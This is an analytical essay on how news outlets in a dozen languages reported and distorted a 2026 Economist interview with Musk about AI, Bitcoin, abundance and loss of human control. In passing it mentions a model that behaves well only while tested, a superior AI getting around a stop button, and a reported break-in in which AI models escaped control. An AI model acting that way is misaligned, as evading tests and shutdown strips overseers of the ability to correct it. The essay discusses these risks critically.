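IBTimes UK had made the connection a month before the interview, in *Why Trillionaire Elon Musk Believes Only Bitcoin Can Survive the Coming AI Collapse* (2026). The article contains no statement by Musk that only Bitcoin can survive, and it describes him predicting abundance, not collapse. Its evidence is that SpaceX had disclosed holding 18,712 Bitcoin, that Musk had supported cryptocurrencies in the past, and that he had posted on X about deflation. The post makes much the same argument he later made to Minton Beddoes.

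The text of the June article is much more careful than its headline. It points out that the disclosure doesn't mean SpaceX is replacing ordinary financial assets with cryptocurrency, and that Bitcoin may not work as a long-term safeguard. It mostly attributes the case for Bitcoin to "advocates" and "supporters", but the headline attributes their belief to Musk.

Other sites made the link more loosely. The Turkish news portal Haberler ran *Elon Musk'tan yapay zekanın geleceğine dair çarpıcı açıklama* (2026) in its cryptocurrency section on 25 July, although the article's description is only about AI overtaking people and taking control. Readers of that section might well assume the forecast is related to the price of Bitcoin.

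### What Musk has said about Bitcoin and AI

The best support for IBTimes UK is a podcast Musk recorded with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, released in November 2025. Musk said that "money disappears as a concept" once AI and robotics can satisfy everyone's needs, because people will no longer need it as a database for allocating labour. According to cryptonewz's *Elon Musk Predicts the Death of Money, Suggests Energy-Based Bitcoin Will Survive*, he thought energy would then become the real currency and suggested that Bitcoin already reflects this by converting power into digital value.

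Traders Union's *Elon Musk: Advanced AI may eliminate need for currency* quotes Musk's reason, "You can't legislate energy." Governments can create unlimited money, but somebody has to generate electricity. Computers on the Bitcoin network use large amounts of electricity to compete for new coins, so nobody can issue coins by decree. Traders Union adds that Musk called the scenario hypothetical and dependent on technological breakthroughs.

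So Musk himself had connected Bitcoin with a future in which AI makes money obsolete. A reporter could fairly have written that he praised Bitcoin in 2025 for its basis in energy and said in 2026 that money wouldn't matter in ten years. Those statements don't amount to a bet that Bitcoin will be the last money, and "Will Survive" in the cryptonewz headline is a stronger claim than the article attributes to him.

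His more recent remarks about cryptocurrency were cooler. Kubinec (2026), in *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin*, reported in April that Musk had told the jury in his case against OpenAI that most crypto coins are scams. Musk conceded that some have merit, but he would probably have sounded more enthusiastic if his commitment were growing.

### What the companies own

Anyone can check the claim of "growing commitment", because SpaceX and Tesla have to disclose their holdings. SpaceX reported 18,712 Bitcoin on 31 March 2026, the same number as three months earlier. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Has More Bitcoin Than Estimated, Filing Shows* (2026) gives the same number for the end of 2024. According to the crypto news site Unchained, SpaceX bought 25,724 Bitcoin in 2021, so it has since parted with more than a quarter of them.

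Tesla held 11,509 Bitcoin at the end of March, according to the news site Glitchwire, which cited the company's quarterly filing. The stock-research site AskFuzz reported that the number was unchanged at the end of June. Glitchwire dates Tesla's last Bitcoin transaction to January 2025, while AskFuzz says Tesla has made none for nearly four years. By either account, Tesla bought no Bitcoin in the 18 months before the interview.

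| Company | Bitcoin held | Unchanged since at least | Purchase cost | Latest reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 18,712 | end of 2024 | $661 million | $1,293 million (31 March 2026) |
| Tesla | 11,509 | January 2025 | $386 million | $674 million (30 June 2026) |

Webull dates the $674 million value of Tesla's bitcoin to 31 March, but that must be a mistake. The figure works out at about $58,600 per coin, which matches the price at the end of June, not the price of roughly $68,000 at the end of March.

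Both companies held a steady amount of Bitcoin, but its dollar value had been falling. SpaceX's holding lost $344 million, or 21%, in the first quarter of 2026. Tesla recorded its third quarterly loss in a row on its coins. SpaceX could have bought more between April and July, but IBTimes UK's description doesn't suggest that it did.

The word "growing" may have been an honest mistake. Before SpaceX filed for its share sale in May, public trackers put its holding at about 8,285 Bitcoin. The filing showed more than twice that. According to *SpaceX Discloses 18,712 BTC, Set to Become 7th Largest Public Bitcoin Holder*, the coins had been on the balance sheet for some time and only the duty to itemise them was new. A writer who compared the old estimate with the new figure could easily have concluded that SpaceX had been buying heavily.

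The companies own the coins, and their filings don't establish how much Bitcoin Musk owns himself. He has enough power at SpaceX to influence whether it sells, but even analysts who think the holding reflects conviction aren't sure the conviction is his. In Kubinec's *SpaceX’s $1.4 billion Bitcoin hoard is a strategic reserve* (2026), the Bloomberg analyst James Seyffart attributes it to Musk "and/or someone higher up in his close circle". Seyffart has a point that keeping Bitcoin through such large price swings takes some belief in it, so "lasting commitment" would have been a defensible phrase.

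### Whether the bet makes sense

The holdings are very weak evidence of Musk's view of AI. Both companies first bought Bitcoin in 2021, years before he told Minton Beddoes that money wouldn't matter. Kubinec puts SpaceX's Bitcoin at about 1.8% of its assets, and the experts Kubinec quotes see it as a long-term reserve for spare cash or perhaps a hedge against inflation. SpaceX's spending on AI is much better evidence of what Musk expects. The company invested $12.7 billion in equipment and buildings for AI in 2025, about 19 times what it paid for all the Bitcoin it still owns.

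It would also be odd for someone who predicts deflation to buy a hedge against inflation. Bitcoin's supporters like it because the fixed limit on its supply protects savers when governments create too much money. If prices are falling, ordinary cash protects savers too. In the earlier example, where prices halve, each dollar buys twice as much.

Bitcoin could still do better than cash in that case. If its supply didn't grow while output tripled, and people wanted to use it as much as before, each coin would buy three times as much. Musk also thinks people will need money for the next ten years, so he could own Bitcoin for that period and expect it to become useless afterwards without contradicting himself.

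It is much harder to see why Bitcoin would outlast money in general. Its supply is limited, but people want it because they can exchange it for other things, which they wouldn't need to do if robots provided everything free. For this reason, the Bitcoin newsletter bitcoinstrategy, in *Will AI Make Money Obsolete?*, called Musk's prediction "almost existential" for Bitcoin's believers and set out to defend the currency against it. IBTimes UK presented Bitcoin as Musk's answer to a future without human control, while the newsletter, a committed supporter of Bitcoin, understood him to mean that it might not be needed.

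Musk's remarks about energy don't remove the difficulty. Producing a bitcoin uses electricity, but the owner can't turn the coin back into electricity. Someone who expects energy to be the real currency would do better to own power stations and batteries. According to its filing, SpaceX spent $697 million in 2024 and 2025 on Tesla's Megapacks, which are industrial-scale batteries. That is slightly more than it paid for its Bitcoin.

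## What changed in other languages

The first reports in other languages appeared within hours of the video. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости published *Маск рассказал, когда ИИ станет умнее человечества* (2026) at 23:59 Moscow time on 23 July. The Russian state broadcaster RT en Español followed three hours later with *Musk predice cuándo la inteligencia artificial dejará atrás al ser humano* (2026). The next day, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) covered the interview in Arabic, and the Colombian magazine Semana published *Los humanos probablemente ya no estarán a cargo* (2026).

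Coverage continued for another five weeks. In Mexico, Vanguardia published *Elon Musk, primer trillonario del Mundo, comenta sus posturas políticas y económicas* (2026), and the news agency InfoQuest (อินโฟเควสท์) published a Thai version, *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026). In August, Laranjeira (2026) wrote a Portuguese article, *Elon Musk deixa o aviso*, 15min published a Lithuanian one, *Elonas Muskas*, and Alvy (2026) wrote a Spanish blog post, *Las predicciones de Elon Musk, el moderno «Casandra», para el futuro cercano*. On 29 August, ИноСМИ, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, published *Маск объяснил, когда человечество утратит контроль над ИИ* (2026).

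The Chinese, Hungarian, Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Swedish reports bring the total to twelve languages besides English. These reports are the ones that searches happened to find, not a random sample, and the searches barely covered French, German, Hindi and Korean, if at all. The table therefore can't show how often the press in any language misreported Musk. Its several faulty Chinese reports and single Lithuanian report, for example, are not evidence that Lithuanian journalists are more careful.

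| Outlet or writer | Date (2026) | Headline in close translation | Likely source | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| РИА Новости, Russian | 23 July | Musk allowed that AI will surpass humanity's combined intelligence in 5 years | unknown | "roughly" went |
| RT en Español, Spanish | 23 July | Musk predicts when artificial intelligence will leave human beings behind | unknown | little, since "predicts" marks a forecast |
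| Emarat Al Youm, Arabic | 24 July | Musk: Within 5 years AI will outpace the minds of all humans | unknown | "may" became "will" |
| 赵, Chinese | 24 July | Musk's latest interview: AI may wipe out humanity, but like a rocket with a 20% chance of exploding, I'd still board and enjoy the ride! | short clip | Minton Beddoes's comparison became Musk's |
| Semana, Spanish | 24 July | "Humans will probably no longer be in charge": Elon Musk's drastic prophecy for the coming years | unknown | her question and his answer became one quotation |
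| Haberler, Turkish | 25 July | Striking statement from Elon Musk on the future of AI | unknown | none |
| Sina, reprinting Kuaikeji, Chinese | 26 July | AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity! Musk: Don't press the stop button, enjoy this journey | probably Wallstreetcn | an old estimate became a fact |
| АПН, Russian | 26 July | Elon Musk told "The Economist" that an age of universal abundance will come, but people will become like chimpanzees | short clip | both forecasts became firmer |
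| Huxiu, Chinese | 27 July | Musk admits to The Economist: America blocks chips, but once China closes the loop it is the leader | full interview | "good chance" became "is" |
| Népszava, Hungarian | 27 July | Elon Musk: AI will exceed humanity's entire intelligence within five years | unknown | "may" and "roughly" went |
| El Economista, Spanish | 27 July | Elon Musk foresaw the end of money and work: his 100 most powerful phrases | full interview | optional work became no work |
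| Il Foglio, Italian | 28 July | Elon Musk's version | full interview | none |
| อินโฟเควสท์, Thai | 29 July | Elon Musk warns! AI smarter than humans in another 5 years | probably an English article for investors | a guess became a warning |
| Laranjeira, Portuguese | 1 August | Elon Musk leaves a warning: humans may lose control of the Earth to AI by 2036 | unknown | "probably" became "may" |
| 15min, Lithuanian | probably 12 August | Elon Musk: AI will become uncontrollable, but will bring people unprecedented abundance | unknown | both forecasts became firmer |
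| futurexlab, Japanese | by 12 August | Elon Musk interview (full text) | full interview | none |
| ИноСМИ, Russian | 29 August | Musk explained when humanity will lose control over AI. Time is running out | probably the short clip | "Time is running out" is new |

The date for 15min comes from the web address of its photograph.

Most of these changes could have happened because Musk is hard to translate, because outlets copied already altered reports, or because they wanted to give local readers something that concerned them.

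### What became of "may" and "unlikely"

Every one of these languages has a way to say "may", and most of the writers used it somewhere. Emarat Al Youm's headline used a one-letter Arabic prefix that means "will", but its first sentence used the particle for "may" and qualified the five years with "approximately". The Thai agency also left "may" out of the headline and put it in the text. Both outlets translated the hedge correctly and lost it only when somebody wrote the headline, as happened in English at Business Matters.

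РИА Новости reported Musk's prediction with three different degrees of certainty on one page. The headline that appears when someone shares the article is a promise to tell readers when AI will become smarter than humanity. In the headline on the page, Musk allows that this will happen in five years. In the description for search engines, he is "convinced" that it "may" happen in about five years.

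ИноСМИ belongs to the same state media group, but five weeks later it wrote that AI will surpass the sum of human intelligence in five years, without the word "may". It also put The Economist's name in brackets after the headline, so readers will probably think the magazine wrote "Time is running out". In the page's title, ИноСМИ presented The Economist's title for the short clip as a quotation from Musk.

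Musk's remark about the stop button is an even better test, because it has five Chinese versions. He said that at times he sort of thinks that perhaps "we probably shouldn't press it".

- In the transcript that 赵 published on Wallstreetcn, people would not necessarily be right to press it.
- Huxiu has "probably shouldn't", which is the closest.
- The Kuaikeji article on Sina has "shouldn't lightly", though its headline orders readers not to press it.
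- A later Sina post has a plain "shouldn't", in quotation marks.
- In the introduction on cnyes, he would absolutely never press it.

Chinese writers could evidently be as tentative as Musk, so where his doubt disappeared, the language wasn't to blame.

In its running text, Népszava reports Musk as saying that people "probably" shouldn't press the button, and correctly describes the 10 to 20% as an earlier estimate that he did not withdraw. A highlighted line nearby omits both qualifications and gives as fact that there is no need to press the button and that there is a 10 to 20% chance of robots exterminating humanity. Népszava also changes the timeframe in the question about control from ten years to five, and adds a definition Musk did not give, that human intelligence includes knowledge, behaviour and culture.

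"I think it is unlikely" was harder to translate, because a translator has to decide what "it" refers to. 赵's transcript keeps the ambiguity. Minton Beddoes asks Musk if he is sure that people will no longer be in control, and he replies, "I think that is not very likely." Anyone who read only this would think that Musk expects people to stay in charge. Kuaikeji correctly took him to mean that people were unlikely to stay in control, but overstated his view, writing that he considered a complete loss of control "extremely likely".

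Semana did best, with "Humans will probably no longer be in charge". Musk never said that sentence, so it shouldn't be in quotation marks, but it conveys his meaning more accurately than the English title of the clip. Laranjeira's "may lose control" is weaker than what Musk said, since he thought it probable. The article's description for search engines presents him as one of the leading figures who are increasingly concerned, although he had just told Minton Beddoes that he had decided to look on the bright side.

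Alvy's blog post removes hedges through its format, not through any difficulty with language. It turns the interview into ten numbered predictions, almost all in the plain future tense. Six of the dates have a symbol for "approximately", so readers can see that Musk was unsure when these things would happen but not that he was unsure whether they would. Alvy also puts AI's superiority in practically every job at around 2036, a year Musk did not give for it. The list is at least easy to check, and Alvy promises to revisit it in 2036.

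### Mistakes that came from translating

Some errors seem to come from translation itself. Musk told Minton Beddoes that the road to hell is "mostly paved with bad intentions", reversing the proverb, and added that it has a few well-intentioned paving stones. In 赵's transcript, the road is paved with good intentions, "although a few people mean well", which makes no sense. The translator, human or machine, evidently expected the usual proverb and wrote that instead. Another Chinese summary, 看点资讯's *马斯克预测AI五年内超越人类智力* (2026), keeps "bad intentions".

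In The Economist's full interview, Musk says he "would expect" AI to be far greater than the sum of human intelligence in ten years. Argentina's El Economista changes the meaning more subtly, with "espero que", which can mean "I expect that" but more often means "I hope that". Musk was forecasting this outcome, though he may well hope for it too.

The headline in Mexico's Vanguardia calls Musk the first "trillonario". A Spanish "trillón" is a million times an English trillion, so the headline, read strictly, overstates his wealth by a factor of a million. Alvy used the correct word, "billón". Vanguardia's article is tagged as AI-assisted, but that doesn't prove software made the mistake, since people confuse these words too.

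The clearest distortion is in Il Foglio, because machines translated Musk's words twice. The paper produced its Italian summary with its own AI tool and a long prompt from the editor, then used AI again for the English edition. The English edition therefore puts quotation marks around words Musk didn't say, and readers have no reason to suspect that the quotations went through Italian. His "bumpy road" became a "bumpy ride", which is harmless. But Musk said he had gone "from exhilaration to terror", and the English edition has him describing the future as "thrilling and terrifying", which turns a remark about his mood into one about the world.

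### The rocket on Wallstreetcn

赵's headline puts Minton Beddoes's rocket comparison in the first person, as if Musk had come up with it to explain his view of extinction, when he had only said yes to it. The headline gives only the top of her range, 20%, and combines her question with "enjoy the ride", which Musk had said more than a minute earlier about AI in general.

The article makes the same mistake. 赵 writes that Musk used a rocket launch to draw a vivid analogy, but the next sentence quotes the host's question, which shows that the host came up with it.

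The article correctly says only that Musk did not deny the risk, but the section heading above gives 10 to 20% as the probability of humanity's end without attributing the figure. 赵 also calls the five-year forecast "extremely clear" just before quoting it with the qualifiers "about" and "may".

The headline is partly defensible, because Musk did say he would get on board, and it conveys his attitude fairly well. But choosing an image yourself suggests more conviction than agreeing to someone else's, especially when the image includes a one in five chance of being blown up.

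### From one Chinese site to the next

Copying is the easiest of the three causes to show. The 20% article on Sina names the technology site Kuaikeji as its source, and its headline includes the name of a third site, DoNews. A notice at the end says that reprinting the article doesn't imply responsibility for its accuracy.

Wallstreetcn was probably the original source. Both articles contain the same Chinese sentence about Musk's many earlier warnings that AI could end humanity. Identical sentences can come from a shared source, but the articles also contain the same mistake.

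Minton Beddoes told Musk, "you seem to have decided it's inevitable." Wallstreetcn's transcript attributes her remark to Musk and changes "you" to "everyone", so that he says everyone now seems to have decided it's inevitable. The Kuaikeji article says Musk believes AI's unstoppable advance is already "the consensus of the industry". It probably drew on a version like Wallstreetcn's, because Minton Beddoes was describing only Musk's view.

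Musk's "incredible abundance for all" similarly became "huge benefits" for everyone on Wallstreetcn and a "huge dividend" for all mankind in the Kuaikeji text. Both headlines also mention enjoying the journey, although neither article quotes Musk saying this.

This evidence shows that the articles are related, but not who copied whom. Both date from 24 July, and the reprint gives no hour for Kuaikeji's original. Both writers may have used another Chinese text. Wallstreetcn is more likely to have come first, since it printed a whole transcript and Kuaikeji only a few paragraphs.

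Sina also carried a much better version than the 20% article, under the headline with 或 ("may"). That report credited The Economist and carried a Global Times keyword. One account posted it at 00:56:30 on 26 July, five seconds before another account posted the 20% article. Two days later, a third account, 看点资讯, put both abundance and the risk of killer robots in its headline and correctly described the 10 to 20% as an earlier estimate.

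### A warning about consciousness

On 19 August the Sina user 洗碗机在转 published *马斯克警告AI自主意识* (2026), whose headline has Musk warning of AI's "autonomous consciousness". He didn't use that term in the interview. Il Foglio reports that he wanted to "spread consciousness into the future", but he was talking about Mars and the universe.

This is a bigger change than the one in the 20% headline, which misuses a number Musk did give. The August post changes what he was talking about. Whether an AI has experiences is a different question from whether people can control it, and a machine could take over without being conscious. The writer seems to have noticed this problem, and later concedes that "what Musk calls" autonomous consciousness has no settled scientific meaning and that he is mostly describing AI that plans and acts without instructions.

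The post also replaces Musk's reason for leaving the stop button alone. His reason was that the most likely outcome is abundance. In the post, he thinks a superior AI would notice the button and get around it, so engineers should align AI during training instead. That is a respectable argument about AI safety, but it isn't his, and it makes his optimism look like doubt that a stop button would work.

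The term has no English original, so translation can't explain it. The other news that the writer combined with the interview is a more likely influence. On 5 August China's Ministry of State Security had published an article on WeChat called "When AI learns to act on its own", and the post cites that article alongside the OpenAI break-in. The post also carries the hashtag "Musk warns of AI autonomous consciousness" and answers questions that readers supposedly ask. Perhaps somebody wrote it, or had software write it, to match a phrase that people were already searching for, though nothing on the page proves this.

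### Chips and other local interests

Huxiu took its headline from the point about Chinese chips, the seventh of ten in its article. Minton Beddoes had suggested that the Chinese would become the leaders in AI, and Musk replied, "There's a good chance that they are the leaders at some point." The body of the article reports this as a probability, but the headline presents China's lead as certain once it can make its own chips. The headline also says Musk "admits" this, which implies reluctance, although he had volunteered most of it.

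The article also changes Musk's reasoning in a way that flatters China. Musk said AI is "a function of whatever the limiting factor is", chips or electricity, but Huxiu turned this into a formula, AI capability = chips × electricity. By Musk's reasoning, a country with electricity for four data centres and chips for one can run one. Multiplying the two gives four, so Huxiu's formula counts electricity that China can't yet use.

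We can see the choice of subject but only guess at the reason for it. Chinese readers presumably care about American export controls. Huxiu also used a different title for sharing, about humans losing their dominant position in ten years, so its editors may have wanted two chances to attract readers. Wallstreetcn ignored the subject, probably because it worked from the clip, which appears to leave out the discussion of China.

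An angle that suits one country's readers can also be copied elsewhere. cnyes used the traditional characters read in Taiwan to publish the prediction that China will eventually lead, though people there may feel differently about it. Its text is the same as Sina's, so copying explains the angle better than any Taiwanese interest.

Local interest did not always make a report less accurate. 席 wrote for Chinese readers about their jobs and savings, and kept the "may" in Musk's five-year guess. He warned that Musk's claims about Chinese electricity and chipmaking were personal views that still needed checking. He also told readers to keep saving despite the prediction that money might not matter in 2036, which depends on reliable robots, enough energy, a guaranteed income and public provision for health, housing and old age. Il Foglio used the interview to accuse Europe of treating AI as mainly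 a matter of rules, and the Thai agency ended by asking whether it was too late to invest. Both kept "may" or "could" in the five-year guess.

### Abundance without control

Some non-English outlets fit both halves of Musk's view into a headline. 15min wrote in its headline that AI will become uncontrollable but bring people unprecedented abundance. Musk was less sure of either. In the summary below the headline, AI "may" pass humanity's combined intelligence in five years, and people will "most likely" face some change five years later. The headline overstates both predictions by leaving out this doubt, but readers still learn that he expects people to lose control and live well.

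АПН reversed the halves, putting abundance first and people as chimpanzees second. On its own, the second half could suggest that people will become stupid, but the article explains Musk's point that chimpanzees can't control anything when people are around. It calls abundance the most likely outcome, as he did, but states the loss of control as a certainty and presents the 10 to 20% as his current forecast.

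АПН translates "Let's enjoy the ride" rather well. It uses a stock Russian phrase, "relax and enjoy it", which people say about things they can't prevent, and prints the English words beside it. Its translation of Musk's remark about the stop button is less faithful. His "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side, and he only sometimes thought that perhaps the button should stay unpressed. In АПН's quotation, leaving the button unpressed becomes the conclusion, though the quotation keeps "probably".

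АПН then moves on from the interview without a subheading. The next paragraph reports the American journalist Tucker Carlson's theory that AI agents make 70% of trades in oil futures and have detached the price of oil from reality. The article then turns to the break-in at Hugging Face, which it says OpenAI failed to trace to its own models for nearly a week. It doesn't claim that Musk was talking about the break-in, but it uses the same Russian word for the control it says people will lose in ten years and the control that OpenAI's models escaped in July. It also never says when Musk gave the interview.

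## What most headlines left out

Reporters had to drop most of the 85-minute interview, which usually does no harm. An omission distorts a claim when knowing the missing part would change how readers understand it. IBTimes UK's headline "No Way to Stop It", for example, reads differently once you know that Musk went on to explain how companies could hold back a dangerous model.

### The proposal for competitor review

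Musk was responding to a plan that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed the week before, for a body that would test the most advanced models before release. According to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*, Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. It would test for hacking ability, biological risks and deceptive behaviour. Musk called the plan "a good starting point for discussions" on X. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that everyone at the frontier of AI now agrees on the idea of outside testing.

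In The Economist's full interview, Musk says that he talked to Hassabis for a few hours before the plan came out and recommended something quicker. Put together from several answers, it has four steps:

1. The leading AI companies hold a call every week or every few weeks to discuss safety and security.
2. Before one of them releases a model far more intelligent than anything available, its competitors get a week or two to test it for harmful effects.
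3. If they find a serious problem, they recommend a pause while the company fixes it.
4. If the company does nothing, they alert a government, which can limit the release.

Chinese companies would take part, and the government that steps in could be China's or America's. Musk wanted all this "immediately". When Minton Beddoes said people kept telling her that some system had to be in place within six months, Musk replied that six months is a long time.

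He argued that officials who don't build frontier models can't easily tell whether one is safe to release, while competitors can and have an incentive to point out a rival's faults. His example was Amazon's warning to the White House about Anthropic's Mythos. He also compared the scheme to the Motion Picture Association, through which the American film industry rates its own films.

Neither comparison fits very well. Amazon makes AI models, but it is also one of Anthropic's biggest investors, so its warning doesn't show how a pure competitor would behave. Studios don't rate each other's films, because the association employs a board of parents to do that, which is closer to Hassabis's plan than to Musk's.

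### Would competitors be honest?

Minton Beddoes raised the problem of trust more than once. There are only about five of you, she said, so why haven't you done it already? She also asked if Sam Altman wouldn't think that Musk was going to "nick all his ideas". Musk answered that a company wouldn't have to hand over its model, because competitors would test it through an API, which lets them send questions and receive answers without seeing how the model works inside.

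Altman would have some reason to worry. An API protects a company's code, but rivals would still learn what its model can do a week or two before the public does. They could also use the model's answers to train their own models, unless the company limited how many questions they could ask.

Later she pointed out that the heads of these companies insult each other on social media. Musk explained at length why he isn't a fan of Altman, praised Anthropic's people as well-intentioned, and concluded, "if we have to talk, we'll talk." When she asked whether he had proposed the scheme, he said he had suggested it to Hassabis and guessed he would talk to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, too.

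She also said that people would worry about letting a group of model builders decide what is safe. Musk replied that governments should have the power to step in, as the American government did with Mythos. This leaves a gap in the plan, because a government would step in only when a company and its competitors disagree about a danger. Those are the hardest cases, and Musk had just said that officials lack the knowledge to judge them.

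The best defence of the scheme is that checking a fault is easier than finding it. If a competitor can show officials that a model will break into a bank's computers on request, the officials don't need to know how the model was built. The scheme would work less well for dangers that nobody can demonstrate in a week, such as a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

A company reviewing a rival's product may exaggerate its problems, because it gains from a delay. If every company expects to be reviewed in turn, they may also all go easy on each other. Musk mentioned only a third possibility, that rivalry produces honest criticism.

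Eleven days before the interview, Musk conceded that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). A company that is behind learns the most from seeing everyone else's models early. Reporters explaining his proposal should probably mention this, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

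### Who reported it

Quiroz-Gutierrez's report for Fortune focused on the proposal and compared it with what companies already do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already follow a version of Musk's first step by sharing information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, though they don't show each other unreleased models. Musk's xAI is not a member. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that President Trump signed an order in June asking companies to voluntarily let the government oversee unreleased models.

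Fortune's report is also incomplete, leaving out the Chinese companies, Minton Beddoes's worry about model builders judging themselves, and the five-year forecast. Fortune's article and IBTimes UK's headline give very different impressions of the interview.

The proposal takes up about a third of the short clip, *Elon Musk on AI*. The video's description mentions it, but the title is about losing control. The Economist's written article explains the proposal clearly, including the part about China. Gizmodo doesn't mention the proposal.

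Only two headlines in this coverage mention rules for AI: Fortune's and the Sina headline about China taking the lead. The Sina headline adds that China and America should cooperate on regulation, but that was mostly Minton Beddoes's point. She said the two countries would need to work together, while Musk talked about including Chinese companies and about either government acting against a dangerous model.

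Leaving out the proposal changes how Musk's other remarks sound. "Let's enjoy the ride" suggests he had given up, unless readers also learn that about three minutes later he recommended regular safety calls between rival companies.

### He had said it before

The five-year guess that many reporters treated as the interview's main news was its least new part. Musk has been predicting for years when AI will overtake people, sometimes meaning any single human and sometimes all humans together.

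Musk had been predicting when AI would overtake humans since at least 2020. The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* covered his interview with the New York Times that year. In April 2024 he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would probably become smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, as Morris (2024) reported for Fortune in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. He gave new dates in Riyadh that October and two more at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with the investor Larry Fink transcribed by the World Economic Forum. NDTV quotes a further forecast from June 2026.

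| Date | Any one human, or "humans" in general | Implied year | All humans together | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | by 2025 | no forecast | none |
| April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | 2025 | within five years | 2029 |
| October 2024 | able to do anything a person can in a year or two | 2025 or 2026 | about three years after that | 2028 or 2029 |
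| January 2026 | "smarter than any human by the end of this year", or next year at the latest | 2026 or 2027 | "probably by 2030 or 2031" | 2030 or 2031 |
| June 2026 | "smarter than humans in every way", "probably not more than a year or two away" | 2027 or 2028 | no forecast | none |
| July 2026 | no date | none | "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years" | about 2031 |

In Morris's wording, the second forecast of April 2024 is that AI will be smarter than "every human on earth", which could mean each person separately. Musk must have meant everyone combined, because he had just given an earlier date for AI passing any single person.

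Musk's forecast for when AI will be smarter than any one human slipped from 2025, as he put it in April 2024, to 2027 or 2028 by June 2026. He usually said it was one or two years away, so the predicted date moved later by about a year each year. In January 2026 he effectively acknowledged missing the 2025 date when he told Fink that such an AI "might" arrive by the end of that year. He gave a much later date only in March 2025, when Ted Cruz asked him about a ten-year period.

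The forecasts about all humans together look steadier, since they all fall between 2028 and 2031. But Musk said "five years" in April 2024, January 2026 and July 2026, so his target moved about 27 months later over those 27 months. The forecasts are too few and too close together to show whether he has a particular date in mind or always puts it about five years away. If he still says five years in 2028, it will clearly be the second.

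None of this makes the forecast wrong. Someone who predicts a very large change two years too early can still have understood it better than people who didn't expect it at all. In 2020 Musk added that his prediction "doesn't mean that everything goes to hell in five years", only that "things get unstable or weird", which describes what happened fairly well. But readers who know that he has had to move his dates will take "roughly five years" less literally than readers who see only a headline with a firm deadline.

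Morris warned readers that Musk's forecasts are often premature. Musk had said for years that self-driving Teslas were coming soon, he had predicted that SpaceX would reach Mars by 2024, and Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late. His judgement of competitors has also been unreliable. In September 2025 he said that winning was "never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", less than a year before he called it the leader. He nevertheless told Minton Beddoes that AI development is "pretty much happening as I thought it would".

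### What was actually new

Musk's views on AI had not changed as much as some outlets claimed. The introduction to Sina's article says he "completely overturned" his past line on AI, and IBTimes UK also presented his position as a striking shift. But at Davos six months earlier, he had predicted "amazing abundance" from robots and AI and said people needed to be very careful to avoid ending up in *Terminator*. He closed by recommending optimism, telling Fink that it is better for quality of life to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. His "philosophical conclusion" in July was much the same.

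Gizmodo, the most hostile of the major reports, correctly points out twice that Musk had said such things before. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, also wrote that Musk had repeatedly described a future without wages and had recently put a ten-year deadline on it.

Musk's ten-year forecasts were new. When Fink asked him in January how success would look in 10 or 20 years, Musk began, "I don't know what's going to happen in 10 years." In July he said that money wouldn't matter in 2036 and that people probably wouldn't be in charge. Reporters could have asked what had changed his mind in six months. Competitor review also seems to have been new to the public, and most reporters skipped it.

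### What he sells

The Economist called Musk's optimism convenient for him because his AI company is building software to do office work, Tesla is building humanoid robots, and he plans to run AI from data centres in space. Morris had made a similar point in 2024, when Musk was trying to raise billions for xAI. Morris wrote that Musk's forecasts tend to be premature, "especially when they revolve around products he is trying to sell".

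In July, neither Fortune's report on competitor review nor Gizmodo's article mentioned this, though Gizmodo criticised Musk for almost everything else. Il Foglio advised readers to separate the entrepreneur from the politician and listen to the entrepreneur. That may help with his views on immigration, but not with this problem, because it is as an entrepreneur that Musk has a commercial interest.

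For example, Musk said at Davos that electricity was what limited AI, and that space would be the cheapest place for AI data centres within two or three years. His company SpaceX launches the rockets that could carry them there. He may well be right about the electricity, and he may have gone into that business because he believes it, but reports that mention the shortage should also mention his commercial interest in the solution.

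When Musk explained to Minton Beddoes why fund managers press companies for quick profits, he said that once you understand the incentive structure, "the behavior naturally follows".

His interests also affect how he talks about competition. In August, Landymore (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that Musk had given a reason why his company needed to build powerful AI before others do, but Landymore found the reason impossible to follow. The conclusion that his company must get there first is convenient for Musk, who had told The Economist that trying to stop AI was hopeless and one might as well join in.

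### The people who disagreed

Few reports quoted anyone who disputed the forecasts. Royle interviewed Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, who said, "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like." Royle contrasted this with Musk's claim that money won't matter in 2036. Ibrahim doesn't discuss his five-year guess in the article, so citing her as rejecting it would be wrong.

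In the headline, Ibrahim warns that the odds of AI wiping out the human race are "not zero" and disagrees with Musk's predictions. But Musk had given the same answer on the odds, telling Minton Beddoes "It's not zero" two weeks before the article appeared. Ibrahim added that anything more precise would be "just me guessing", which is a better reason for not giving a number than Musk's reference to the heat death of the universe.

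Josh Bersin, an analyst who writes about the workplace, did address Musk's five-year guess in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*. He quotes Musk accurately, including the "may", and objects to Musk's use of the word "intelligence". Bersin divides intelligence into horsepower, information, judgement and wisdom, and thinks AI may lack quite a bit of it.

Bersin has found a real weakness, since Musk never said how to measure the sum of human intelligence, but Bersin's own answer goes too far. He writes that being human is "what intelligence is all about". If that is true by definition, no machine could match human intelligence, whatever it could do. Musk had already made an exception for "being human, perhaps". Bersin also hopes to calm people who fear for their jobs, but an employer who replaces an accountant with software will want correct accounts and probably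 won't care whether the software is wise.

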